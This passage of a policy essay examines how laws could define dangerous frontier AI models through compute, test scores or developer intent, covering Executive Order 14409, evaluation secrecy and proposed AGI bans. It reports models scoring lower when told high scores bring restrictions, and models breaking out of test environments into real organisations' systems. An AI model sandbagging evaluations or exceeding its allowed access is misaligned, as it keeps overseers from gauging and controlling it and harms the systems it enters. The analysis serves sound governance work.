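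Legislators also can't easily predict when a test will become too easy to be useful. One of AISI's measures is the length of the hacking tasks a model can complete reliably, based on how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or almost tripling each year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, an almost sixfold increase each year, and newer models then beat that projection too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI also expected every model released in 2026 to fail Zero Energy. Naming a particular test in a statute would therefore be a mistake. The statute could describe the dangerous ability and let an agency replace the test when necessary.

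A test can also measure the wrong thing. One of Anthropic's benchmarks tests whether models can find 1,829 already published software flaws, and Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, Help Net Security reports. A model's training data may have included information about some of these flaws, so its score might not show how well it finds new ones. Broad indexes that combine many benchmarks can mislead too. If two models had the same index score but one was much better at real work, a threshold on the index would treat them as equals. These errors can occur even when a model performs as well as it can, and a model that deliberately underperforms creates a further problem.

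### How companies word their own thresholds

The leading developers already use capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, which describe when they will add safeguards. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework if it can do either of two things. The first is to write working exploits for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, using flaws of every severity that the software's makers don't yet know about. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

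OpenAI's definition of Critical describes danger far better than a number of operations does, but it is hard to apply as a legal test because OpenAI doesn't define "many" or "hardened" and sets no success rate. Zero Energy is close to the second description, except that the target was simulated. Irregular's tests on real systems are closer to the first, but GPT-6 Astra failed most of the hard tasks in those tests. OpenAI still rates both Astra models as Critical, which is the cautious choice.

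A public body could set a common threshold that it can enforce, using the wording of companies' own thresholds as a starting point. This would be better than a law covering any model that reaches its own developer's highest threshold, because that law would place fewer duties on a company that wrote a vague or very high threshold than on one that wrote a clear and cautious one.

### Executive Order 14409

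The United States government has begun to use a performance definition. In Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, President Trump told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models. They must also determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of the order in the Federal Register, doesn't mention compute, size or cost. The benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

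The order gives the NSA director the final "determination", after consultation with other officials, but it is unclear what the director determines. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) takes it to mean which models are covered. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) describes a power under the order to decide when to share assessments with developers. The order's wording could also mean that the director sets the threshold.

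Participating developers can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other "trusted partners", which the two sides choose together. The order rules out using this arrangement to create a mandatory licence, and it gives developers no right they could enforce in court.

The government restricted particular models before it had finished the framework. On June 12 it imposed the export controls that made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon had reported a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, and this apparently prompted the controls. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises the government for acting without a formal test or an agreed threshold.

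Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It released the model broadly on July 9, after the administration agreed. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, regardless of the order's wording. That seems to describe the companies' experience fairly, although the export controls used powers outside the order.

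The White House said it had completed the framework by the August deadline, according to The Next Web, and officials went through it with industry on August 4. Sources told Axios that the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

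"Closed-source" is a design feature, or at least a choice about release, and doesn't measure how well a model can hack. The framework excludes open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, however dangerous they are. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was promoting the worldwide use of American open-source AI on the day the White House told developers about this exclusion. But Diario TI reports that Haigh expects that during 2027 open-weight models will gain the ability shown in the Zero Energy test. Users could then remove the safeguards, and nobody could recall the downloaded copies.

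"State-of-the-art" also sets a relative threshold, so a developer that reaches a dangerous ability a year after the leaders might avoid review.

It isn't clear how far the government has put the framework into practice. In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models", but didn't name the companies taking part. In September, industry sources told Axios that they still didn't know how to define a covered model (*Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026). One of them summed up the government's definition as "you know what I mean". The White House still hadn't published the framework in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

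A separate agreement between the administration and six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, may provide some outside checking. The companies have promised to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). But an auditor hired by a company would not decide which models the order covers.

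### Should the test be secret?

There are good reasons to keep a hacking test secret. Public tasks can end up in training data, and a model may then score well by remembering the answers. A developer who wants a low score could also train a model to fail at exactly those tasks. Realistic tasks may contain unpatched software flaws or reveal how the NSA breaks into networks.

These reasons justify hiding the tasks but not the whole standard. The government could still publish which abilities it tests, the score that makes a model covered, how many tokens the model may use, and whether its safeguards are on during testing. Developers would then know roughly whether their models would be covered. Publishing the score might help a developer aim just below it, but that would be difficult without knowing the tasks.

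Critics of the order mostly worry about accountability. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objects that a company can decline to take part but can't stop the government from labelling its model. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that officials also don't have to tell the company how they assessed the model. A company that doesn't know its score can't point out a mistake such as the misconfigured router in AISI's network.

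The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director helps set the standard and then judges models against it. It proposes using research centres that already do classified work for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres don't depend on money from AI developers. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. Outsiders could then check the test without publishing it, but developers would have no way to appeal unless the law added one.

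The public has also lost a source of information about models' capabilities. Officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing unit in the Commerce Department, to pause publishing its findings while the government carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to detect. The order gives no criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get early access to powerful models. The Center for American Progress warns that an administration could secretly favour its political allies, or hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out under the present rules.

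### Can a test give enough warning?

The main objection to performance definitions is that no scores exist until there is a model to test, so a ban on training can't rely on them. The delay also matters for less strict rules, because a model can do damage inside a company before release. One of the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in was an unreleased prototype.

A partial answer is to test unfinished versions during training. Before Astra's release, its preliminary test results were strong enough that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level. The company responded by testing its safeguards and security controls more heavily, without waiting for proof that the model had crossed the threshold.

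Such tests give more warning when they take place more often. Suppose a training run lasts 100 days and uses compute at a steady rate. If the developer tests the model each time its training compute doubles, the last two tests might come on day 50 and day 100, and a dangerous ability could go unnoticed for almost 50 days. Testing every ten days would cut the gap between tests to ten days.

The cost of running the tests is unlikely to be an obstacle. Twelve attempts at Zero Energy come to about $2,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, and they can run in parallel while training continues. Building a good test is the expensive part, but developers can reuse it.

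Early tests can miss abilities that appear late. After pre-training, a model may be bad at following instructions or using tools, and a short period of further training can change that, as it did with OpenAI's o1. A developer should therefore test again after each later stage, and act on a score somewhat below the level that would be dangerous in a finished model. This will cause some false alarms, which are tolerable if they lead to more testing and better security, but much harder to justify if the developer has to stop training.

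Executive Order 14409 allows this kind of early warning, since it lets developers ask about models "under development", but the White House has reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions as close to public release as possible. Those versions most accurately reflect what users will get, but by then the developer may already have been using the model internally for months.

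## How can measured performance be understated?

Developers usually want their models to score highly because customers and investors compare the results. A law that imposes duties based on high scores gives developers a reason to want lower ones. A developer whose model scores just above the capability threshold may have to pay for audits and safeguards that a competitor just below it avoids.

Published benchmark results are a poor guide to how developers would behave under a law that imposed duties on high-scoring models, because companies had good reason to try hard when they produced those results. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI testing, argues that when scores affect regulation or reputation, companies have an incentive to steer test design towards their models' strengths. Under such a law, they would have reason to steer it towards their models' weaknesses.

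A developer can only understate its model's abilities so far, because it still has to impress customers. Many of the skills that help a model fix software flaws also help it exploit them, so a regulator should be suspicious if a company advertises a model as excellent at programming but reports that it is very poor at hacking.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for the most advanced models, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, normally requires outside testing, but a low score can exempt a developer. On quick benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, the model must score no higher than an earlier model that counts as safe. The developer must also allow for measurement error and know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. Even with these conditions, an understated score on the developer's own quick tests can excuse the developer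 from the outside testing most likely to show that the score was too low.

### Testing without much effort

The simplest way to get a low score is to put little effort into testing. Testers who leave out good prompts and tools will underestimate the model, even if they falsify nothing. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* is meant to reduce this risk.

The number of attempts alone can decide the result. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each task in a hacking test on any one attempt. With one attempt per task, it will solve about 10% of them. With twelve independent attempts, where one success is enough, the share is:

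1 − 0.9^12 ≈ 0.72

A law with a 50% capability threshold could cover a model under one scoring rule and exempt it under another. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that OpenAI allowed GPT-5 twelve attempts in some hacking tests and Google DeepMind allowed Gemini 2.5 Pro between 10 and 50.

The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared how eight developers described their elicitation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave details. The institute found no mention of elicitation for the models it checked from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. These five companies may have tested carefully without describing it, and no law at the time gave them a reason to keep scores below a threshold. But a regulator who received a report without these details couldn't tell whether a low score was due to the model's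 limits or to inadequate testing.

Careful elicitation leaves a long record. Ten governments and the bodies that test AI for them have agreed on guidance for outside testers. The guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), tells testers to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final ones, and to keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs. A half-hearted effort would leave a short record, perhaps with a single prompt and many instructions that the model misunderstood and nobody tried to fix. If a developer had searched for the settings that gave the worst result, a complete record would include the rejected settings that scored higher.

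The EU code sets a minimum standard for this effort. Developers must try at least as hard as the people who might misuse the model, and must give it the tools it is likely to have in use. This standard should stay useful longer than a fixed list of techniques, because it rises as criminals become more skilled. However, somebody has to judge how skilled they are, and the developer has a reason to underestimate them. The best check is for independent testers to repeat the test, since the developer would have to explain why if the testers got a much higher score.

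### Testing the wrong version

A developer could submit for testing an early version of the model, or the public product, whose safeguards hide some of its abilities. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that usage limits may also keep testers of a public product from running enough attempts. Developers also have many models at once, including research models and versions for particular customers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that an audit of the best-behaved model can be accurate and still miss a much riskier one.

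Even the right model can perform badly if the company hosting it uses a compressed copy or faulty settings. The International Network recommends comparing test results with the developer's published scores and investigating large differences. That check works only if the developer wanted its published scores to be high, so a regulator should compare scores on general abilities that the developer advertises to customers. The regulator should also record exactly which version it tested so that it can compare that version with the one on sale.

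The EU code says testers should have access to the model version with the fewest safety measures, and that 20 business days is enough time for most tests. Outside testers have often had much less time. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access for testers. At the lowest, testers can only ask the model questions and read its answers. At the middle level, they can also see some of its internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. At the highest, they can examine all of its parameters and fine-tune it. More access makes testers less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but it also takes staff time and could expose trade secrets or help a dishonest tester misuse the model. Charnock and colleagues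 think companies can manage most of these problems with precautions common in other industries, such as temporary accounts and secure rooms for reading documents. They suggest that the highest level might suit cases where the decision to release a model depends on the results. It seems at least as justified when the results determine whether the law applies to a model.

### Removing only what the test samples

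Developers can leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which doing so kept models from learning about biological threats. If a model really lacks a dangerous ability, its developer deserves lighter duties.

Measured performance can understate a model's abilities when a developer removes only those the test measures. If a hacking test uses only flaws in web browsers, for example, a developer could produce a model that is poor at attacking browsers but good at attacking everything else. Much worse performance on the official tasks than on closely related ones would suggest this, but wouldn't prove it, because leading models often fail at tasks that look easier than ones they can do.

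To check for understated performance, testers can write new tasks on neighbouring topics, or fine-tune the model to see whether the missing skill quickly returns. Fine-tuning requires the highest level of access. Details of the training data would also help, but companies usually share little about it.

### Using the model before the test and improving it afterwards

If the law requires a test only before release, a company in no hurry to sell its best model could postpone the test while using the model internally to write code and help with research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says leading companies already have internal systems more capable than their public ones.

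Computing records can lead a regulator to a large model that nobody has tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors check how a company divides its hardware between developing models and running them. If the company can't account for some of its computing, it may not fully understand its own activities or may be misleading the auditors. Counting compute is therefore useful even when dangerous models are defined by measured performance.

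The EU code requires lighter tests throughout development, at points that the developer can set by time, training compute or the number of people with access. It doesn't require a full assessment until just before the model goes on the market. A stricter rule would require a full assessment before staff begin using the model widely.

A developer could also test a basic model and then add tools, inference compute or further training. This is easy to notice because customers will usually hear about the improvement, but *Frontier AI Auditing* finds that companies frequently update their systems without giving outside testers access again. Under the EU code, if a model's abilities change materially, the developer must finish reassessing it before offering the changed version to customers.

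The developer decides which changes are material, and small changes add up. A model that scored 40% and gained two points from each of six updates would exceed a 50% threshold, even though no single update looked material. The developer should therefore compare each new version with the last fully tested one. The code also requires developers to update the reports on their most capable models every six months, with some exceptions, which should eventually reveal a gradual rise.

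Retesting can't work the same way for open-weight models, because users download them and make their own improvements. The original test has to account for the tools and training that users are likely to add.

### When the model recognises the test

A model may underperform on a test without its developer intending it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and that in some experiments they scored lower when told that high scores would lead to restrictions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, it is unclear how reliably future systems will recognise well-designed tests.

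Penalties for dishonest companies don't solve this problem, because a model's performance can be understated even when nobody at the company has done anything wrong. Apollo Research (2026) notes that the EU code requires developers to use elicitation methods that minimise this risk, and to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a model is acceptable.

### Public tests or secret ones?

Keeping the test tasks secret makes it harder for a developer to remove exactly the skills they measure. However, a model often runs on its developer's own servers, so the developer could read the test questions as they arrive. The EU code forbids developers to store or analyse this traffic without the testers' permission, but that rule may not be enough for a classified test. The government could run the model on its own machines, but then the developer would have to hand over the model's parameters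 and trust the government to protect them.

The main disadvantage of a secret test is that outsiders can't contest it. Hickok (2026) points out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that Executive Order 14409 doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress or give any role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Journalists and researchers therefore can't find out what the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently.

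A company that thinks the government has wrongly covered its model has an obvious reason to complain. A decision that wrongly clears a model is just as hard to contest as one that wrongly covers it. A researcher who saw a supposedly weak model break into a network would have no way to show what the official test had missed.

A regulator could keep its current tasks secret and publish them when it retires them. Outsiders could then check whether past results were fair, and developers would learn the style of the test but not the next set of tasks. This would work well for short questions, but it would be expensive for simulated networks like Zero Energy and unsafe for tasks that use unpatched flaws.

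### Staff, whistleblowers and penalties

One person would find it hard to falsify a score alone, because engineers run the tests, researchers see in their daily work how well the model performs, and managers approve the report. Any of them could inform the regulator. Knowingly reporting a false score may also be fraud. A performance definition is therefore harder to evade if staff can report wrongdoing safely and the penalties are large. A company can still keep such a secret for years, as the diesel emissions scandal showed.

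Existing protections for whistleblowers are weak. The EU code mentions not retaliating against staff who inform the authorities, but only as one example of a healthy attitude to risk. The experts who led the drafting saw gaps in legal protection. They recommended that the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, set up a dedicated channel for anonymous reports.

The American penalties are small too. In New York and Illinois, the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it. The European Commission has stronger powers, including ordering recalls, which could cost a company far more than a $1 million fine. It has been able to order recalls, demand information and gain access to models since August 2, 2026, according to the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*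 (2025).

Laws against fraud do little to prevent weak elicitation. A manager can give the testing team only two days and a small budget without lying or needing accomplices, so a whistleblower would have little to report. If a specific minimum standard required developers to certify that their testers had 20 business days, a stated number of tokens and a version of the model without safeguards, giving testers less would mean making a false statement, which an employee could expose.

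### What can a low score prove?

Even an honest test can't prove that an ability is absent. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can establish the least a model can do, but not the most. A model that breaks into a test network clearly can do so, but one that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it a poor prompt, too few tokens or the wrong tools. Models also sometimes have abilities that researchers haven't noticed, as *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns, and nobody will have written a test for those.

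A law can exempt a model on good evidence, without proof that it deserves the exemption. If the law required proof, no model could ever qualify, and every performance definition would fail. A low score is fairly good evidence if independent testers had full access, a month and a large budget, and very poor evidence if the developer spent two days on the test. The law could cover a model after one high score that others can reproduce, whoever obtained it. It could accept a low score only from a test that met the minimum standard, and only until the model changed or testers found better methods.

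*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) also recommends building a margin of safety into thresholds. If testers expect determined users could add 15 points to a model's score, a law meant to cover models capable of scoring 50% should set its threshold at 35%. The lower threshold would cover more harmless models, but it would allow for the improvements people usually find after a test. A developer could still evade it by deliberately lowering the score by 30 points, so the regulator would also need independent testers with access to the underlying model.

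## Can a developer's intent or knowledge define the model?

An intent definition classifies a model by what its developer is trying to build, regardless of how much compute the model uses or how it scores on tests. This is useful because a developer can make its model score badly on a test, but can hardly employ hundreds of people on a project without telling them what the project is for.

### Outlawing the attempt

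In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, TsviBT (2024) asks how a government with enough political support could stop research aimed at machines more capable in general than humanity. The blogger, who admits to knowing "roughly nothing about policy", sets aside chip controls, inspections and tests because they don't target that research specifically. TsviBT suggests making it a crime to write an AGI, to pay someone whose job description explicitly mentions making one, or to conspire to write one. A statute might replace the term "AGI" with "computer programs that learn, perform tasks, or answer questions in full generality".

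Courts already judge states of mind that nobody can observe. TsviBT notes that a killing is murder only if the killer intended to kill and did not reasonably believe that the victim was about to kill them.

An intent rule has no numerical threshold, so better training methods can't make it obsolete. It covers methods nobody has invented yet, and it applies from the day a team starts work, before there is a model to test. MIRI's proposed research restrictions would require inspectors to recognise forbidden methods, but under an intent rule even a familiar method would be illegal if its users were trying to build an AGI. The conspiracy offence would also cover two companies that agreed to split a training run so that each stayed below a compute threshold.

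TsviBT thinks a ban would slow the research even if people could physically evade it, because most researchers want to publish and to do work their society considers good or at least neutral. An FBI mandate to investigate might discourage them further, even if the eventual charge was for a loosely related crime. That would give investigators a lot of power over people they couldn't convict of the actual offence.

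Laws against hacking presumably keep most students out of their school's grades database, but online piracy is still common. TsviBT also imagines a company that openly hires nuclear scientists to build a bomb. The authorities would presumably close it long before it tried to smuggle uranium, even if the staff said they were only doing theory on a whiteboard. A leading AI developer is more like the bomb company than the pirates, as long as it needs a large team and billions of dollars. If the work keeps needing less compute, a few people may manage it in private, and the ban will become much harder to enforce.

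### How a prosecutor would prove the aim

Prosecutors would have to infer a developer's aim from what people say, write and pay for. Public statements are the easiest evidence to find. For example, Microsoft has set up a team to pursue what it calls "humanist superintelligence", and Meta has renamed its research arm to emphasise superintelligence, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*.

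On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, "We believe it is imperative to continue building smarter AI." They look ahead to superintelligence in the same statement, but also call for limits on how capable it becomes relative to people. Lawyers could therefore cite the statement as evidence for or against an intent to build a dangerous model.

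Job advertisements are more specific than mission statements. TsviBT's second offence makes the job description part of the crime, so a prosecutor would only have to show what it said and that the company paid someone to do the job. Internal plans, such as a plan to automate the work of an entire research department, would be better evidence still, because a company has to give its engineers targets they can work towards.

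Spending shows the scale of a project better than its purpose, since the same chips can train a new model or serve existing customers. But a prosecutor could compare the spending with the company's stated purpose. For example, a company that claimed to be making a customer-service tool would have trouble explaining a training run of 10^27 operations.

Employees can also testify, and some might well cooperate. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that in September, current staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly endorsed a bill to ban superintelligence. Employees' testimony would matter most where a company officially forbids something but rewards it with bonuses and promotions.

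### Relabelling, accidents and delay

Companies can talk openly about superintelligence because pursuing it is legal. If the aim carried a prison sentence, they would describe their work differently. TsviBT anticipates that developers could disguise the work as building a "generalist scientist tool-AI" and say they wanted it to be good at thinking and bad at acting independently.

Existing companies would gain less from relabelling than new ones. A court couldn't punish a company for what it said before the law existed, but it could use those statements to work out the purpose of a project that still had the same staff, code and plans. A new company that took legal advice from its first day would leave no such record.

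Legislators could widen the definition to include the disguises, but TsviBT's wording is already very wide. A program that answers questions "in full generality" could be an ordinary chatbot or a machine that surpasses humanity. An intent rule still needs a description of what the developer must not try to build. If that description is a number of operations or a test score, the rule has that measure's weaknesses. If it is a phrase, developers and prosecutors will disagree about what it covers.

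Some dangers also arise without anyone intending them. OpenAI later acknowledged that the models that broke into Hugging Face in July had also accessed four other services, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments run by outside companies and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. A Meta model hacked another company after a misconfigured test gave it internet access.

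There is no sign that the developers wanted any of this, so a rule requiring intent to harm would not have applied. TsviBT's offence requires only intent to build a very general system, and a prosecutor could argue that at least some of these companies had that intent. But the offence would not cover a company that set out to build a modest coding assistant and ended up with something far more capable.

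A law can also use intent to protect developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February and separate from the state's frontier law, would shield frontier model developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. Developers would also have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. The bill would therefore protect a developer from liability for a disaster caused by its ordinary carelessness.

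Proving intent or knowledge is slow, which is a serious problem for a ban. A training run can finish in months, while a contested prosecution of a large company often takes years. TsviBT answers that the threat of prosecution would deter people even with few convictions, which is plausible for employees who don't want to risk prison. To stop anyone willing to take that risk, the government would need a faster power, such as a court order halting the work while the case continued.

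### Strict liability for dangerous abilities

Katalina Hernández (2025) replies to TsviBT in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*. Some campaigners define the AI they want to ban as any AI that could lead to human extinction. Hernández objects that a rule defined only by that outcome can't take effect until extinction has happened, when nobody would be left to enforce it. Ordinary criminal law can tolerate vague definitions because society survives even terrible mistakes, such as a court confusing murder with manslaughter.

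Hernández also thinks an AGI ban would probably begin as product-safety law, as the AI Act's list of prohibited practices did. That list forbids companies to sell or use certain systems, such as those that manipulate people, but allows them to develop such systems. Violations are mostly punished with fines, which companies would treat as a business cost while operating as close to the legal limit as possible. Multinationals do the same with tax, and Hernández guesses that they get away with about 80% of what the law was meant to stop.

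Hernández instead proposes strict liability, regardless of the developer's intentions or care, for precisely defined "precursor" abilities that make a catastrophe possible. He gives autonomous replication, large-scale resource acquisition and systematic deception as examples. A prosecutor would have to prove what the system could do, but not the developer's state of mind.

Hernández gives three precedents, which support the proposal to different degrees. Under European data protection law, regulators can fine a company for inadequate security even if nobody intended a breach. But a company can comply by taking suitable precautions, so the duty is closer to one of reasonable care. European product liability applies no matter how careful the manufacturer was, but only after a defect has caused damage. American export control fits best, because supplying restricted software without a licence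 can be a violation regardless of intent and before anyone is hurt.

An exporter can look up whether its software is on the export control list, but a developer may not know that its model can copy itself to other machines until training is well under way. If merely having such a model were an offence, the developer could break the law before anyone knew the ability existed. It would be fairer to require developers to test during training, and to stop and report when a listed ability appears. This duty would still apply before any harm, but it would depend on good tests, and a developer could evade it by making little effort to draw out the model's abilities.

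The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act shows how hard it is to define precursors to superintelligence precisely. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill in September 2026, and it has little chance of passing in the present Congress. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, it would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause development of systems trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new federal department had written safety rules.

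The bill also forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's critical article *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill defines this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

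Reason points out that the sponsors say today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, so the bill would apparently outlaw models already in use. Whether a model "greatly" accelerates research is also debatable. The testing organisation METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's help with research. People would disagree about whether a doubling counts as "greatly". Hernández would presumably want a figure and a method for measuring it.

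The bill uses the developer's state of mind to decide who goes to prison. Company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly violate it could face up to 20 years, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and taking it without justification, so prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone wanted to build superintelligence. The bill would also penalize anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the prohibitions, according to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office. Penalizing attempts comes close to TsviBT's idea.

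Separating the two questions makes sense. A government may need to shut down a dangerous system whoever is to blame for it, but it should have evidence of blame before it imprisons anyone.

### Would a vague rule deter better?

Several readers of Hernández's post disputed the need for precise limits. Harold, a lawyer in Tokyo, described how Japan's National Tax Authority treats companies that follow the letter of the law but defeat its purpose. The agency keeps the limits ambiguous and decides for itself when a company has violated the spirit of the law. It also publishes answers to companies' questions, but doesn't consider itself bound by them if a company exploits a loophole in bad faith. Harold thinks an AI authority could work the same way.

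A simple calculation shows why this might deter companies. Suppose that going further is worth $200 million to a company and the penalty is $1 billion. Under a precise rule, the company can go right up to the limit without risking anything. Under a vague one it has to estimate its chance of being punished, and on money alone it should hold back if that chance is above:

$200 million ÷ $1 billion = 20%

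The result depends on the penalty being large. New York and Illinois cap the fine for a first violation at $1 million, and at that level even certain punishment wouldn't change the company's decision. Vagueness also deters people whose work is harmless, because they can't be sure the authority will agree that it is.

Hernández replied that companies would move their most dangerous projects to countries with looser rules. Harold answered that any treaty needs the power to stop that, however it defines its terms. Harold also conceded that ambiguity can encourage corruption and instability, and relied on the Japanese authority's professionalism to prevent them. A vague rule could also fail in the United States, where courts can strike down criminal laws that don't give fair notice of what is forbidden. The Japanese approach would therefore be easier to copy in licensing decisions than in prison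 sentences.

Another reader compared precise definitions to the former American ban on assault weapons. In this reader's view, much of that ban concerned whether a gun looked military, so more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. The reader would prefer that the American and Chinese governments publish a long list of forbidden activities, also forbid any new way of building superintelligence, and back these bans with the threat of military force.

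Hernández doubts that this would work, because companies' lawyers would search whatever the governments signed for loopholes. People who helped draft the EU's code of practice had described how successive versions grew weaker after comments from the companies expected to sign it. The reader replied that if companies can still evade or weaken rules when superintelligence is close, everyone may die.

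Both have a point. The assault weapons example shows that precise features are useless if they have little to do with the danger, but not that vague ones would have worked better. A final clause forbidding any new method would cover unforeseen methods, as long as the list before it made the common cases clear. But the reader's plan relies mainly on two governments being frightened enough to act together, and if they were, the exact wording would matter much less.

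### What the developer should have expected

A knowledge standard avoids some of the difficulty of proving intent. The early draft of SB 1047 covered models that "could reasonably be expected" to perform at a certain level. A court applying those words would ask what a competent developer would have predicted from the planned compute, the training data and the results of similar models, regardless of what the actual developer hoped for.

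A law that covered only developers who actually knew what their models could do would give developers a reason not to test. Because the SB 1047 wording includes "reasonably", a developer can't avoid coverage by staying ignorant of something a competent one would have foreseen. Renaming a project wouldn't help much either, because the name doesn't change what its training will probably produce.

The standard still needs a point of comparison. SB 1047 used a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, which no developer had officially reported training. A court might therefore have had to estimate how well a hypothetical model would have scored, then decide whether a reasonable developer would have expected to match it.

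A regulator could settle this by announcing each year how much compute is now needed to reach that level of performance. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that if a federal law used such wording, companies could challenge the regulator's figures in court unless Congress had explicitly given the regulator the power to set them. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, American courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute.

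The harder problem with a knowledge standard is that it exempts the first model to have an ability no competent developer would have expected, and that model may be the most dangerous one. Once the ability is public knowledge, later developers can't claim to be surprised by it, so the standard covers them better than it covers the developer of the first model.

### What regulators do not yet understand

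*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes another possibility, an "epistemic element", for the first model of a new kind. This element would cover models because they are poorly understood and may pose unfamiliar risks. It depends on the regulator's knowledge instead of the developer's.

American chemicals law has a similar rule. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies make or have made in the United States. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, any substance missing from the list counts as new, and a company must submit it to the agency for review before manufacturing it. The list includes some dangerous substances because it records the chemicals regulators already know about, whether or not they are safe.

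An AI law that worked this way would stay partly up to date, because types of model would leave the frontier category as regulators learned about them, and newer types would enter. But somebody would have to decide when a model is familiar enough to leave. The law could use a stand-in such as compute, with the usual problems of compute thresholds, or let a regulator classify models through a set procedure. It would also need a separate rule for models that regulators understand well and know to be dangerous.

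One reader of Hernández's post proposed something close to this, defining AGI as anything except a "Verifiably Incapable System". A system could qualify as verifiably incapable if it was trained only on narrow data, such as protein structures, stayed within a limit on reinforcement learning, or got explicit approval. Another reader objected that a similar definition of nuclear weapons would include a glass of tap water, because nobody could verify that it contains no nuclear material at all.

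A third reader answered that it is easy to list things that are clearly not nuclear weapons, such as anything built to a design from 1925 or anything weighing less than a kilogram. An AI law could likewise exempt old designs and very small models. Most developers would then not have to prove their models safe. Exempting models trained on narrow data is riskier, since such a model can be dangerous within its subject.

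### A drug-discovery model that also designs toxins

Suppose a company trains a model to design medicines, using 2 × 10^22 operations and a large collection of chemical structures. The model learns to predict which molecules are poisonous so it can avoid them. Anyone who changes it to favor poisonous molecules instead has a tool for designing toxins.

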